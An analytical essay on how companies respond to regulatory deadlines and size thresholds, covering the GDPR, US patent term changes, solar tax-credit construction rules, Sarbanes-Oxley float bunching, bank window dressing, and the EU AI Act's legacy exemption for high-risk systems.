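| All | 14.5 | −14% | 0% |
| Advertising | 4.4 | −24% | −6% |
| Hosting | 1.8 | −10% | +5% |
| Visitor statistics | 1.3 | −11% | −2% |
| Social media | 0.8 | −12% | −3% |
| Privacy compliance | 0.02 | +23% | +124% |

The study has no control group, since many sites outside Europe also had to comply for their European visitors. The GDPR probably explains the one-week figure, because little else is likely to have changed so many sites in a few days. The December figure is a less certain measure of the law's effect. Vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the deadline, and at that rate the average site would have used about 15 vendors by December without the GDPR. Some of the initial reduction may therefore have lasted.

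It is unclear why Degeling and colleagues missed the fall. They compared tracking services in January and June, so growth in the spring could have hidden part of it. But they also counted third-party cookies just before and after the deadline and saw no effect. Still, both studies suggest that websites tracked visitors about as much in the second half of 2018 as before.

An automated browser can exaggerate such a fall if it never accepts consent notices, because sites that wait for consent then appear to have no trackers. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) shows that this largely explains an abrupt drop in trackers from May 2018 in one large public dataset. Johnson and colleagues' software didn't click on notices either, so they checked whether sites with consent tools had become more likely to load no vendors, and found they had not. Unaccepted notices also can't explain the recovery,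 because wider use of properly working consent tools would have lowered the vendor count further.

The recovery therefore consists of vendors that sites contacted before the visitor had agreed to anything. Irish and Dutch regulators considered this practice unlawful but found it widespread in 2019. Some hosting services may not need consent, but that is difficult to argue for advertising.

### Gaming, lateness or fear of fines?

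Johnson and colleagues found that only a third of the broken links between sites and vendors had been restored by the end of 2018. Most of the recovery came from sites connecting to existing vendors that they had not used before. This suggests that most sites did not switch their trackers off for the deadline and on again once attention had moved elsewhere, since the same vendors would then have returned. Continued growth at the earlier rate would account for about a fifth of the recovery, and the spread of consent tools for less than 2%.

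Expected fines are the best explanation for the initial fall. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A company with €1 billion in worldwide revenue risks a fine of up to €40 million, even if it earns only €50 million a year in Europe. Johnson and colleagues found only 42 sites in their sample that blocked European visitors altogether.

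Regulators were slow to issue the fines that websites feared in May. The European Commission acknowledged in 2019 that regulators had under-enforced the law, and in a 2020 survey 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked resources. Johnson and colleagues think weaker fear of enforcement may have contributed to the recovery, but they could not observe what websites expected. They used internet searches about the GDPR as a rough substitute, and found that sites had fewer vendors when searches were more frequent. Searches peaked around the deadline and then declined, so other changes over the same months could produce a similar pattern.

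Nobody has measured companies' motives well enough to say what share of these responses each motive explains. Clear gaming of the date seems rare, and the strongest candidate is Facebook's change of contract. Lawful last-minute preparation was much more common, and so was simple failure to comply, both before and after the deadline. The return of the trackers looks more like widespread non-compliance under weak enforcement than a planned use of the schedule.

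Later events suggest that enforcement mattered. In December 2020 CNIL fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies, the first such penalties under the new regime, and gave websites until the following spring to comply. Johnson and colleagues found that vendor use fell again around that deadline, almost three years after the GDPR took effect.

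## What do rushes to file patents and start energy projects show?

Unlike the GDPR, American patent law in 1995 and American energy tax law in 2026 gave lasting exemptions to those who acted before new rules took effect. As with laying a ship's keel, one early step fixed the rules for everything that followed, and that step could take little effort or money. An inventor could keep the old patent term by sending in a photocopy. For years, a developer could secure a tax credit worth 30% of a solar farm's cost by spending 5% of that cost.

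### Seventeen years from grant or twenty from filing

Until 1995 an American patent lasted 17 years from the day it was granted. Congress changed this to carry out the world trade agreement from the Uruguay Round of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Vannette, Hines and Katsulis (2021) explain in *Federal Circuit Holds Prosecution Laches Defense is Available to PTO* that since 8 June 1995 the term has run for 20 years from the earliest filing date the application claims.

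That date can be much older than the application. An inventor can file a continuation, a new application that repeats the description in an earlier one and keeps the earlier date. *GATT and the Patent Office* (1996) notes that an inventor could keep claims pending through several applications for many years. This delay did not shorten the patent under the old rule, because the 17 years began at grant, but under the new rule each year of delay takes a year off the term.

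Applications filed before 8 June 1995 got the longer of the two terms, according to FindLaw's *GATT Significantly Alters U.S. Patent Laws*. If *F* is the earliest filing date and *G* the date of grant, filing in time therefore extended a patent by

$$\max\{0,\;(G+17)-(F+20)\}=\max\{0,\;G-F-3\}\ \text{years.}$$

Applicants gained only if their patents were granted more than three years after the earliest filing date. The hypothetical cases below show how much the gain could vary.

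| Application | Earliest date | Grant | Expiry if filed 7 June 1995 | Expiry if filed a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New invention, quick grant | June 1995 | June 1997 | June 2015 | June 2015 |
| New invention, slow grant | June 1995 | June 2000 | June 2017 | June 2015 |
| Continuation of an old application | June 1978 | June 2005 | June 2022 | June 1998 |

In the last case, filing one day late would have meant that the patent expired seven years before the office granted it. The deadline therefore mattered most to people with old applications, who already had the text they needed to file.

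Applicants filed over 50,000 applications to secure the old status, according to Sterne Kessler's *Hyatt v. Hirshfeld*, and lawyers named the surge the "GATT Bubble". That June, the USPTO's press release *Patent and Trademark Office Handles Upsurge in GATT-Related Applications* described a surge over the last nine days and acknowledged that the new rule had given some applicants a reason to hurry. Some of the 50,000 would presumably have arrived that spring anyway, so the total overstates how many applications were filed early because of the rule.

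### Gilbert Hyatt's photocopies

The inventor Gilbert Hyatt, the best-known applicant of the GATT Bubble, filed 381 applications. Each was a photocopy of one of 11 earlier applications, as Yang, Ferrill and Tabassum (2021) report in *Applicant's Unreasonable Delays During Patent Prosecution Can Lead to Prosecution Laches*. Many claimed filing dates in the 1970s and 1980s. For an application dated March 1975, the new 20-year term would have ended in March 1995, before the new rule took effect.

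A photocopy was enough because an applicant can amend a patent's claims during examination, as long as the original description supports them. Claims are the numbered statements that define what the patent covers. According to IP Update, Hyatt's filings had grown to 45,000 independent claims (claims that stand on their own) by 2003. In the four applications that reached the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, he had waited at least ten years to present the claims.

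Filing the photocopies was lawful. The patent office objected to the delay that followed. It relied on prosecution laches, under which an applicant who delays unreasonably can lose the right to a patent. A district court rejected that defence. In June 2021 the Federal Circuit ruled that the office could use it against an applicant who sues to obtain a patent. A&O Shearman's *Federal Circuit Vacates And Remands District Court's Finding Of No Prosecution Laches* (2021) reports that the court also held that the office had met its burden of proof. The court sent the case back to the district court so that Hyatt could try to show a legitimate reason for the delay.

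This ruling came 26 years after the filings. Even a patent with a 20-year term starting in spring 1995 would have expired by then. The office can use the doctrine to defeat an applicant who abuses an old filing, but it has to prove unreasonable delay from the history of each case. The doctrine is therefore a poor substitute for an end date in the law.

### The rush of March 2013

Another rush followed the America Invents Act of 2011. From 16 March 2013, if two people independently invented the same thing, the patent would generally go to the first to file instead of the first to invent. The Act also widened the prior art, the earlier knowledge that can defeat a patent, to include sales and public uses abroad, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Why So Many Patent Filings Were Filed In The US* (2013) explains. An application filed by 15 March avoided both changes, as did later continuations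 of it, so Baker Donelson's *First Inventor to File Changes Coming* (2013) suggested that clients file by then.

In the week before the change, the patent office received nearly five times its average volume of applications, including nearly 14,000 in a single day, as Davis (2013) reports in *Patent Applications Flood USPTO Before 1st-To-File Deadline*. A normal day brought roughly 1,000 to 2,000 full applications and fewer than 1,000 provisional ones, which are placeholders that the office does not examine and that lapse after a year.

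Other estimates of the surge differ. Managing IP's *How first-to-file affects the USPTO* reports that the office's acting director put it at three to four times the normal level. In *Patent filings increase substantially this month*, the blogger eric190g (2013) repeats counts of about 34,000 full and 24,000 provisional applications for that week, which would be about eight times the weekly rate in January. The three sources may be counting different kinds of application. Davis's figure is probably the best because it comes from data the office released in April.

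Inventors gained less from filing early in the 2013 rush than in the 1995 one. In 2013, filing early changed the test for a valid patent but did not lengthen its term. The term already ran from filing, so submitting a full application six months sooner also made the patent expire six months sooner. An application also protected only what it described, so an inventor who hurried and left out part of the invention could not add that part later and keep the early date for it.

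### When does a solar farm begin?

Tax credits for wind and solar power once depended on finishing a project by a set date. Large projects take years, and some never started because investors feared missing the deadline. Congress therefore began to base eligibility on when construction started, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Oregon Environmental Council v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026). From 2013, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, let developers show in one of two ways that construction had begun.

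One way is to start "physical work of a significant nature". The IRS's *Notice 2025-42* (2025) lists examples such as digging a turbine's foundation or installing the racks that hold solar panels. Factory work also counts, such as starting to build a transformer under a binding contract with the developer, unless the seller normally keeps that part in stock. Planning, getting permits and clearing the site do not count. The IRS looks at the nature of the work and sets no minimum amount or cost.

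The other way, called the Five Percent Safe Harbor, was to pay or commit at least 5% of the project's total cost before the deadline. A developer could do this by buying equipment.

Both methods also have a *continuity requirement*, meaning the developer must keep making progress. The IRS treats this as met if the project is operating by the end of the fourth calendar year after the year work started. A project begun on 20 August 2025 has until 31 December 2029. A developer who finishes later must show that work was continuous, although the IRS excuses many delays, including those caused by permits, grid connections, financing and supply shortages.

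In 2022 Congress made the full tax credits available to projects begun before the end of 2033. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 4 July 2025 ended them much sooner for wind and solar. Those projects had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. Developers thus had a year in which a small step to begin construction could keep the older, longer deadline.

### Five million dollars to secure thirty million

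Suppose a developer plans a solar farm that will cost $100 million, all of it eligible for a 30% credit. In August 2025 the developer buys $5 million of panels that it would otherwise have bought two years later. That purchase qualifies the farm for the credit if it enters service by the end of 2029.

At a discount rate of 5%, a $30 million credit received in four years is worth $24.7 million today. Buying the panels two years early costs about $0.5 million in interest, plus storage. If the developer would build the farm even without the credit, nearly all of the $24.7 million is gain.

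The purchase can make sense even for a doubtful project. Suppose the farm may never get a grid connection, in which case the panels become worthless. Leaving out storage, the developer breaks even when the chance *q* of finishing in time satisfies

$$q(24.7-0.5)=(1-q)\times 5,$$

which gives *q* of about 17%. Any chance better than roughly one in six justifies the purchase. In practice the developer could probably resell the panels or use them elsewhere, so it could accept even worse odds.

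The test has one safeguard, because the 5% is a share of the total cost. If the farm ends up costing $120 million, the developer needed to have spent $6 million, so the original purchase falls short. A cautious developer would therefore buy somewhat more than the minimum.

### The IRS closes the cheaper-looking route

Three days after signing the tax law, President Trump ordered the Treasury to prevent "artificial acceleration or manipulation of eligibility". The IRS responded in August 2025 with *Notice 2025-42*, which made physical work the only way for wind projects and most solar projects to meet the cut-off. The 5% route stayed open only for solar projects of up to 1.5 megawatts. It closed for larger ones on 2 September, according to Stoel Rives' *District Court Vacates IRS Beginning of Construction Notice*.

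The IRS said it wanted to ensure that developers had built a substantial portion of each project by the deadline, but the remaining test sets no minimum amount of work. A developer could in principle qualify with less than $5 million of work on a $100 million farm. The notice did make it harder to qualify with ordinary stock, because panels from a supplier's shelves no longer counted.

It also raised costs for developers who were planning to build anyway. By December 2025, Hopi Utilities Corporation, owned by the Hopi Tribe, had spent 5% of the cost of an 8-megawatt solar project. To meet the physical-work test instead, it had to pay for faster reviews and approvals and for more lawyers and staff. The company no longer expected its second project to qualify.

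In June 2026, less than a month before the cut-off, the district court struck down the notice, which the IRS had justified in a single paragraph. According to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Vacates IRS Guidance Limiting Grandfathering Safe Harbor* (2026), the court found that the agency had not explained how developers using the 5% route were circumventing the law, or why it had rejected narrower remedies. One company had proposed disqualifying purchases from certain foreign suppliers. The conservative group ConservAmerica had suggested more reporting and audits, though it considered worries about gaming "unfounded".

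Congress could have avoided some of this dispute. It tied the meaning of "beginning of construction" to IRS guidance in force on 1 January 2025 for a separate rule on foreign suppliers in the same law, but not for the July cut-off. The IRS could therefore try to change the test for the cut-off partway through the year.

### What developers did before the cut-off

By late June 2026, developers had effectively secured tax credits for more than 200 gigawatts of solar projects, almost enough to double the country's solar capacity. Groom (2026) reports this estimate from the research firm Wood Mackenzie in *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush*. Developers had started work on sites and bought key equipment, but many of the projects still had no buyer for their power, so some of the eligible capacity may never be built.

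Some of the rush was orderly because many developers of large solar projects had planned ahead, according to *5 questions answered as solar tax credits phase out* (Marshall, 2026). Smaller firms had less flexibility. Revel Energy, which builds commercial solar installations in California, had secured credits for about ten projects, compared with the 15 it usually does in a year. In the trade press, *US solar developers are getting creative—and risky—ahead of the safe harbour deadline* (Norman, 2026) reported bolder steps, but a risky claim to have started construction isn't necessarily a sham.

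The court's ruling probably had little effect in the final weeks before the deadline. Heather Cooper, a tax lawyer quoted in *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance* (Acharya, 2026), did not expect it to change behaviour much that late. An appeal could also have closed the 5% route again, and Gibson Dunn advised developers relying on it to document physical work as well.

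Truck sales fell within months of the 2007 emission standard, but solar construction may not fall for years, because developers only had to start building before the deadline. The policy group Energy Innovation expects the backlog to sustain installations until the end of the decade and new large-scale capacity to shrink in the early 2030s. The industry's main trade group warns of a "cliff" as soon as 2028 (Harder, 2026, *Renewables boom faces a Trump-era cliff*). The trade group has an interest in alarming legislators, but under either forecast the slump would come well after the deadline.

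### Why investors want an early, certain date

A developer often borrows against a tax credit years before receiving it, as Hopi Utilities planned to do for its projects. If the credit depended on the completion date, a late grid connection could cost the developer $30 million on a $100 million farm, through no fault of its own. Lenders would charge for that risk or refuse the loan. Tying the credit to an early event that the developer controls removes much of the risk, but that control also makes the event easy to bring forward.

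San Francisco's public utility said that after the notice made the test less certain, developers increasingly ignored its requests for bids, withdrew offers or asked the city to bear the cost if the credits fell through. The city was suing to overturn the notice, so it had a reason to stress the harm, but one would expect companies that had counted on the credit to react this way.

People also disagree about whether early buying defeated the law's purpose. Senator Charles Grassley said Congress had meant to give wind and solar a year to go ahead under the existing guidance. On that view, a developer who bought panels in the spring of 2026 for a farm it intended to build was using the transition as Congress designed it. Several other members of Congress wanted to limit the credits to projects with significant physical construction before the deadline. Buying panels for a farm that is unlikely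 to be built is harder to defend on either view, but the invoice looks the same as one for a farm the developer intends to build.

### Limits on a cheap start

Hyatt could qualify cheaply with photocopies, and the developer with panels, because neither had to wait for a customer or an official's approval and both could leave most of the expensive work until later. A patent applicant could write new claims after filing, and a developer could finish designing the farm after buying the panels. A rule that required a granted patent or a working solar farm by the deadline would have been hard to game, but it would have punished people for delays at the patent office or the grid operator.

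The four-year limit deals with this better than prosecution laches does. After 2029, panels bought in the summer of 2025 are much less useful for qualifying for the credit, whether or not the IRS suspects the developer of gaming. The limit works like the launch deadline for the first generic drug, except that it doesn't depend on a court decision in someone else's case. But during the four years, a developer can leave the panels in a warehouse and do almost nothing. After that, the developer can argue that the delay is covered by the long list of excusable ones. Projects started in the final rush have until the end of 2030, so it is too early to know how many developers will finish on time and how many will ask for more time.

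Congress could have put a similar limit on the old patent term by letting patents applied for before June 1995 run for 17 years from grant, but never beyond June 2020. Ordinary applicants would still have had ample time. The patent in the table's last case would have expired two years earlier. A patent granted in 2015 would have lasted five years instead of 17, so applicants would have had much less reason to keep photocopied applications pending for decades.

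## What happens when duties depend on size measured on a set date?

A solar developer needed to take an early step only once, but when a duty depends on a company's size, the regulator usually measures that size every year, often on a single day that everyone knows in advance. If many companies shrink to get under the threshold, there will be more companies just below it than if sizes were distributed smoothly. Economists call this excess bunching. Window dressing is a narrower term for shrinking only around the measurement day and then growing back. An example is the company that let three contracts lapse over New Year to stay under 50 staff.

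Counting companies by size on the measurement day can show that they bunch just below the threshold, but not why. A company that gave up a profitable expansion, one that shrank for a week and one that misreported its size would all appear just below it.

### The $75 million line

The best evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires managers to assess the internal controls that keep their company's accounts accurate, and requires an outside auditor to vouch for those controls. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) notes that a significant part of the cost is fixed, so it burdens small companies most. An industry association put the cost of compliance at about 0.5% of revenue for the average multibillion-dollar company and close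 to 3% for some small ones.

From 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, repeatedly postponed these duties for companies with a public float below $75 million. Congress made their exemption from the auditor's check permanent in 2010. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, managers or very large shareholders. A company with 10 million shares at $10 each, 3 million of them held by these insiders, has a float of $70 million. Whether a company falls below the threshold depends on its float on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter, usually at the end of June.

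Once a company's float (the value of its shares held by outsiders) reached $75 million, the full duties were hard to shed. Until December 2005, a company could generally shed them only if its float and revenue were both below $25 million for two years in a row. After that date, its float had to fall below $50 million. A company with a float of $76 million on one day in June could therefore owe the full duties for years, so a small reduction in float on that day was unusually valuable.

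### How many companies stopped just short

Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected the floats that companies reported in their annual filings from 1993 to 2015. He sorted those between $50 million and $150 million into bins $1 million wide and drew a smooth curve through the counts, ignoring the bins between $66 million and $83 million, where companies might be reacting to the line. The curve then gives an estimate of how many companies would have been in those bins without it. The excess below the line is

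$$B=\sum_{i=67}^{75}\big(N_i-\hat N_i\big),\qquad b=\frac{B}{\bar N}$$

Here *N* is the number of reports in a bin, and *N̂* is the number the curve predicts. Bin 75, for example, covers $74 million to $75 million. Dividing the excess by *N̄*, the average predicted number per bin, gives *b*. This is roughly the largest reduction in float, in millions of dollars, that companies made to stay under the threshold.

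Before 2003 there was no detectable bunching at $75 million. From 2003 to 2015 the curve predicts 1,121 reports between $66 million and $75 million, but companies filed 1,272, an excess of 151. That gives a *b* of about 1.2, so a company whose float was heading for $76 million might trim it to get under the line, but one heading for $80 million would not.

Almost all of the excess, 146 of the 151 reports, dates from 2003 to 2009, or about 21 a year. For 2010 to 2015 the estimated excess is only five reports, and the upper end of the margin of error is 44.

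Companies that keep themselves just under a threshold should leave a gap above it about as large as the excess below it, but the gap in this estimate is only 56 reports. When Dharmapala instead used the distribution from before 2003 as the baseline, the excess and the gap were each about 107 reports. But he scaled the older distribution until the two numbers matched, so the match doesn't independently support the estimate. Both baselines show real but modest bunching.

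Dharmapala thinks the lack of bunching casts doubt on claims that the duties were a large burden, but he points out that companies might also fail to bunch because shrinking is expensive. In terms of the shifting inequality, counting companies shows only whether the saving exceeded the cost of shrinking, not how large either was.

The disappearance of bunching after 2009 has several possible explanations. Auditors and companies may have learned to do the work more cheaply. From 2007, managers of small companies had to assess their controls too, so staying below the line spared them only the auditor's assessment. Companies may also have worried less that the SEC would attach further duties to the line.

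### What companies did to stay small

In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2008, published in final form in 2009), Gao, Wu and Zimmerman looked for the methods companies used to stay below the line. They compared companies still below it with companies that had already crossed it and had little to gain from shrinking back. To allow for lasting differences between the groups, they measured how the gap between them changed from 1999–2001, before the law, to 2003–2005. The sample contains 6,946 yearly observations of companies with a total market value of up to $150 million.

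Being in the exempt group raised a company's chance of having a float below $75 million a year later by 8.5 percentage points more after the law than before it. Companies kept their floats down partly through lasting changes to the business. Exempt companies with floats of at least $45 million, which had the most reason to worry about crossing $75 million, cut investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4% and were more likely to pay cash to shareholders, which lowers the share price.

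Other methods look like window dressing. In the quarter that ended on the measurement day, the share of bad news among the exempt companies' good and bad press releases rose by 29 percentage points relative to the comparison companies. An increase in earnings became 5.4 points less likely in that quarter, and earnings rebounded more than usual in the next. The rebound suggests window dressing because a company whose business had really weakened would have no reason to recover right after the measurement day.

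The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence on investment. The press-release result rests on 175 observations, and the earnings result is only marginally significant. Companies also tend to announce second-quarter earnings after the measurement day, so lower earnings could reduce the float only if investors expected them.

*A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance*, by Nondorf, Singer and You, also found that companies near the line temporarily reduced their market value in the measurement quarter, while the value of comparison companies rose. But the two studies disagree about insiders. Nondorf and her co-authors found that insiders bought more shares, which leaves fewer for outsiders to hold. Gao and colleagues found that insiders sold more, which can lower the price but leaves outsiders holding more shares. They attribute the difference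 to the other study having mixed companies above and below the line. Insider trading is a weak test of shrinking because either buying or selling can count as evidence of it.

A company can also lower its reported float without shrinking. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study by Gao that compared the reported floats of 716 companies with estimates from ownership data. It found that companies likely to face high compliance costs classed more of their shareholders as insiders. Classing more shareholders as insiders could be anything from a defensible choice to misreporting, because the definition leaves room for judgment. Some companies count everyone with 5% of the shares as an insider, while others count only those with 10%.

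Iliev (2010) wanted to measure the cost of Section 404 by comparing companies just above the line in 2004 with those just below it. Bunching was an obstacle, because the comparison is fair only if companies did not choose their side, and some of his 301 companies apparently had. He therefore used each company's float in 2002, before anyone had a reason to manipulate it, to predict which side of the line it would fall on in 2004. According to Dharmapala, Iliev found that small companies that received a temporary exemption had an abnormal return of about 4% relative to others.

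That effect on share prices could itself cause some of the bunching. If investors mark down a company with a float of $77 million by 4% because they expect it to face the new duties, its float falls to $73.9 million. The company then appears to have deliberately stayed below the threshold, though its managers may have intended to cross it.

### A bank on New Year's Eve

A large bank can shrink briefly more easily than a manufacturer can, because many of its assets are loans that last only a day or a week, and it can let some of them lapse. Two kinds of capital rule give it a reason to do so. A leverage ratio requires a bank to have enough capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, for its total exposures, and a surcharge requires the largest banks to hold extra capital that grows with their size and importance. If a regulator measures a bank on the last day of the quarter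 or year, the bank can hold less capital by being smaller on that day.

Suppose a surcharge applies to banks with assets of 100 billion euros or more. A bank holds 120 billion on 360 days of the year and 90 billion on the five days around year end. A year-end test records 90 billion and misses it. A daily average catches it easily:

$$\frac{360\times120+5\times90}{365}\approx119.6$$

Suppose the surcharge would cost the bank 15 million euros a year, and the 30 billion of short-term loans it gives up earn 0.2% a year after funding costs. Dropping those loans for five days would cost about 0.8 million. To bring a daily average below 100 billion, the bank would have to stay at 90 billion for 244 days.

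| Test | Result with one five-day dip | Days at 90 billion needed to pass | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year end only | 90 billion | 5 | 0.8 million euros |
| Average of 12 month ends | 117.5 billion | 45 (nine dips) | 7.4 million euros |
| Average of all days | 119.6 billion | 244 | 40.1 million euros |

Under the month-end average, a bank can't avoid the surcharge by shrinking only in December, but shrinking nine times would still cost less than the surcharge. Shrinking costs more than complying only under the daily average.

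This arithmetic shows the incentive but not how many banks act on it. A regulator would also need figures from ordinary days, since a year-end report alone doesn't show whether the bank was larger a week earlier. A year-end dip may also have an innocent cause, such as customers borrowing less while they close their own books.

### Ten days and two years

The SEC is considering a modest move towards averaging. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), proposed in May, would confine the auditor's check to companies with a float of at least $2 billion and five years of public reporting. The float would be calculated from the average share price over the last ten trading days of the second quarter, instead of the price on one day. A company would change status only after two consecutive years on the other side of the threshold.

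The SEC says it wants to prevent a single day's swing in the share price from changing a company's duties, though it concedes that this may be rare. The average would also make some window dressing harder, although that isn't the SEC's stated reason for it. A company with a float of $2.1 billion would need its share price to average about 5% lower over two weeks, instead of being 5% lower on one afternoon.

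But the number of shares would still come from a single day, a choice the SEC made to keep the calculation simple. A company could still lower its float by reducing outsiders' holdings just before that day, or by classing more shareholders as insiders. A company outside the strict class would enter it only after its float had been at least $2 billion two years in a row, so one that got below that level every second year could stay out indefinitely. The same two-year condition would make it harder for a company already in the class to leave, because it would have to keep its float down on two measurement dates in a row.

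### What averaging costs and what it misses

An average requires more records, and someone has to check them. This adds little work for a bank that already values its positions every day. But a builder with 50 workers and a part-time bookkeeper, who can count the staff on one date, may have to reconstruct the numbers for the rest of the year. If the duty costs little to meet, the extra reporting may cost more than the avoidance it prevents. Dharmapala notes that a sharp threshold can be the best choice once a regulator counts administrative costs, even if it distorts behaviour.

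Averages also react slowly. A company that has 60 units for ten months and 150 for the last two averages 75 for the year. That puts it below a threshold of 100, even though it may stay well above 100 from then on, whereas a year-end test would count it as having 150.

Averaging also doesn't stop a company from actually staying small. The bank at 120 billion would pay the surcharge, but a bank at 101 billion could shed a little over 1 billion for the whole year, at a cost of about 2 million euros, and avoid the 15 million. Companies would continue to bunch just below the line, and more might do so if those that used to shrink for a week chose to forgo some growth instead. Changing the measurement date would not prevent the cuts in investment that Gao and colleagues found. To reduce them, a regulator would have to make the duties increase gradually with size, so that a company never took on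 the whole cost at once by adding one more dollar of float.

Averaging therefore helps most when companies can shrink quickly and cheaply and then grow back, as banks can with overnight loans. It adds little when the measured quantity is already a total built up over time, such as the yearly revenue and training compute used in AI laws.

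## How can the EU AI Act's high-risk deadlines be gamed?

If a company lawfully supplies a high-risk AI system to a single customer before the EU AI Act's high-risk rules start, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting those rules. It has to qualify for this exemption only once, whereas a company that wants to stay under a size threshold has to pass the test again every year. For systems meant for private companies, the exemption has no end date.

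A system is high-risk if it falls under one of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems* identifies those that matter most to private companies, including selecting job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and pricing life insurance. Annex I covers AI that an already regulated product, such as a medical device, depends on for its safety. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have lighter duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee it.

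### One sale exempts every copy

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. They also rewrote the Act's legacy clause, Article 111(2). A high-risk system is now exempt if it is on the market or in use before its duties start, unless its design changes significantly after that date. The Act's bans, such as the one on emotion recognition in most workplaces, still apply to old systems.

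Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. Systems intended for private employers, banks and insurers have no such deadline. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act*, written when the cut-off was still August 2026, calls this a loophole and notes that product-safety law normally sets a date after which nobody may sell non-compliant goods. The Act itself sets a compliance deadline for existing general-purpose models.

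According to recital 39 of the 2026 regulation, the exemption covers a "type and model" of system, not just the copies already sold. If at least one unit was lawfully on the market or in use before the cut-off, the provider may keep supplying other units of the same type and model without further obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

This is far more generous than the American truck standard of 2007, under which a fleet had to buy every truck early to avoid the new technology. It is as if a shipyard could lay one keel before the deadline and then build any number of ships to the same plans under the old limits. The rule makes some sense for factory goods, since two identical scanners from one production line shouldn't need different paperwork because one left the warehouse a day later. But a software company can make another thousand copies at almost no cost.

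Article 111(2) has a small drafting flaw. It refers to "the date of application of Chapter III" as if the chapter had only one, but the original timetable in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) shows that the section on the bodies that assess systems has applied since August 2025. Cuatrecasas takes the clause to mean the date for the relevant group of systems. That reading fits recital 39, and no other seems plausible.

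### A hiring tool launched in November 2027

Suppose a company is developing software that ranks job applicants and expects to finish it in March 2028. Paying for overtime and giving its first customer a free year costs the company 150,000 euros but lets it launch in November 2027. The free year still counts as placing the software on the market, because the Act's definition covers commercial supply with or without payment. In 2028 the company signs up a thousand more private employers, whose copies are also exempt because the software is the same. A rival that launches a similar product in January 2028 has to comply before its first sale.

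Suppose compliance would have cost the company 400,000 euros at the start, the highest estimate that Yew and colleagues cite, and 100,000 euros a year after that. If the software stays on sale unchanged for five years, the exemption saves about 833,000 euros in present value at a 5% discount rate. After subtracting the cost of launching early, the company gains 683,000 euros. If the software were intended for public authorities, the company would have to comply by August 2030, which would reduce the saving to about 293,000 euros and the gain to 143,000.

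The company's customers may save even more. Article 111(2) exempts "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer that starts using the software in mid-2028 apparently escapes its own duties too. If those duties would cost each of the thousand employers 1,000 euros a year, together they save a million euros a year. The exemption could therefore become a selling point, although a cautious employer might prefer a tool whose maker has tested and documented it under the Act.

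It is less clear what happens if a city council buys the software in 2029. The backstop covers systems "intended to be used by public authorities", and the company could say it intended the software only for private employers.

### When does an upgrade end the exemption?

In 2029 the company replaces the AI model that ranks the applicants with a newer one. The software keeps its exemption only if this doesn't count as a significant change. The table shows how far the law settles whether the software stays exempt after this and other events.

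| Event | Still exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First private employer, November 2027 | Yes | The sale came before the cut-off |
| A thousand more private employers, 2028 | Yes | Only the first unit's date matters |
| Security patch, 2028 | Almost certainly | The change is minor |
| Retraining on new applicants' data, 2029 | Unclear | The design is similar but the rankings may differ |
| New ranking model, 2029 | Probably not | The core of the design changes |
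| Same software sold for choosing whom to dismiss, 2029 | Unclear | The purpose changes but the design does not |

Recital 39 is inconsistent about minor changes. The exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", but "any significant change" ends it, which leaves the effect of a security patch unclear. The article mentions only significant changes, and a recital cannot override an article, so a patch should not end the exemption.

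For larger changes, the best guide is recital 177 of the original Act. As reproduced in Holistic AI's *Recital 177*, it treats a significant change as "equivalent in substance" to a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements), and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

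This definition is hard to apply to an exempt system. The hiring tool never went through a conformity assessment, so there is no approved list of planned changes. It also never had to comply with the requirements, so an upgrade can't affect its compliance in the ordinary sense. An authority would presumably ask whether the upgrade would have affected compliance if the requirements had applied. Replacing the ranking model probably would have, because it could change the accuracy and bias of the results for every applicant.

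SRD also lists fundamental redesigns and changes to a system's architecture as likely examples of significant changes. But it argues that the test for legacy systems differs from the Act's other tests for changes. This view is hard to reconcile with recital 177, but because the assessment is missing, authorities will have to adapt the definition somehow.

Recital 177 covers changes in a system's "design or intended purpose", while Article 111(2) mentions only design. If a company starts selling its software, unaltered, for a new purpose such as choosing which employees to dismiss, it can use the article's wording to claim the exemption for systems already on the market, but an authority can cite the recital against it.

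Like the modification rule for old American power plants, the clause may discourage useful improvements. Suppose the company discovers in 2029 that its software ranks older applicants too low. Correcting this may require a redesign that ends the exemption and leaves the company with a bill of 400,000 euros. Discrimination law would still apply, but the company would have a reason to make the smallest correction it could defend.

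Software usually goes out of date faster than a boiler, which limits the problem. Hogan Lovells considers whether rapid progress will force providers to replace or redesign exempt systems, but suggests that most have a specific purpose and may not need significant changes. The need for changes probably varies by product. A bank might use the same credit-scoring formula for many years, while a hiring tool built on a 2027 language model could be outdated by 2029. If the tool uses another company's model through an API, that company may also retire the model and force an upgrade.

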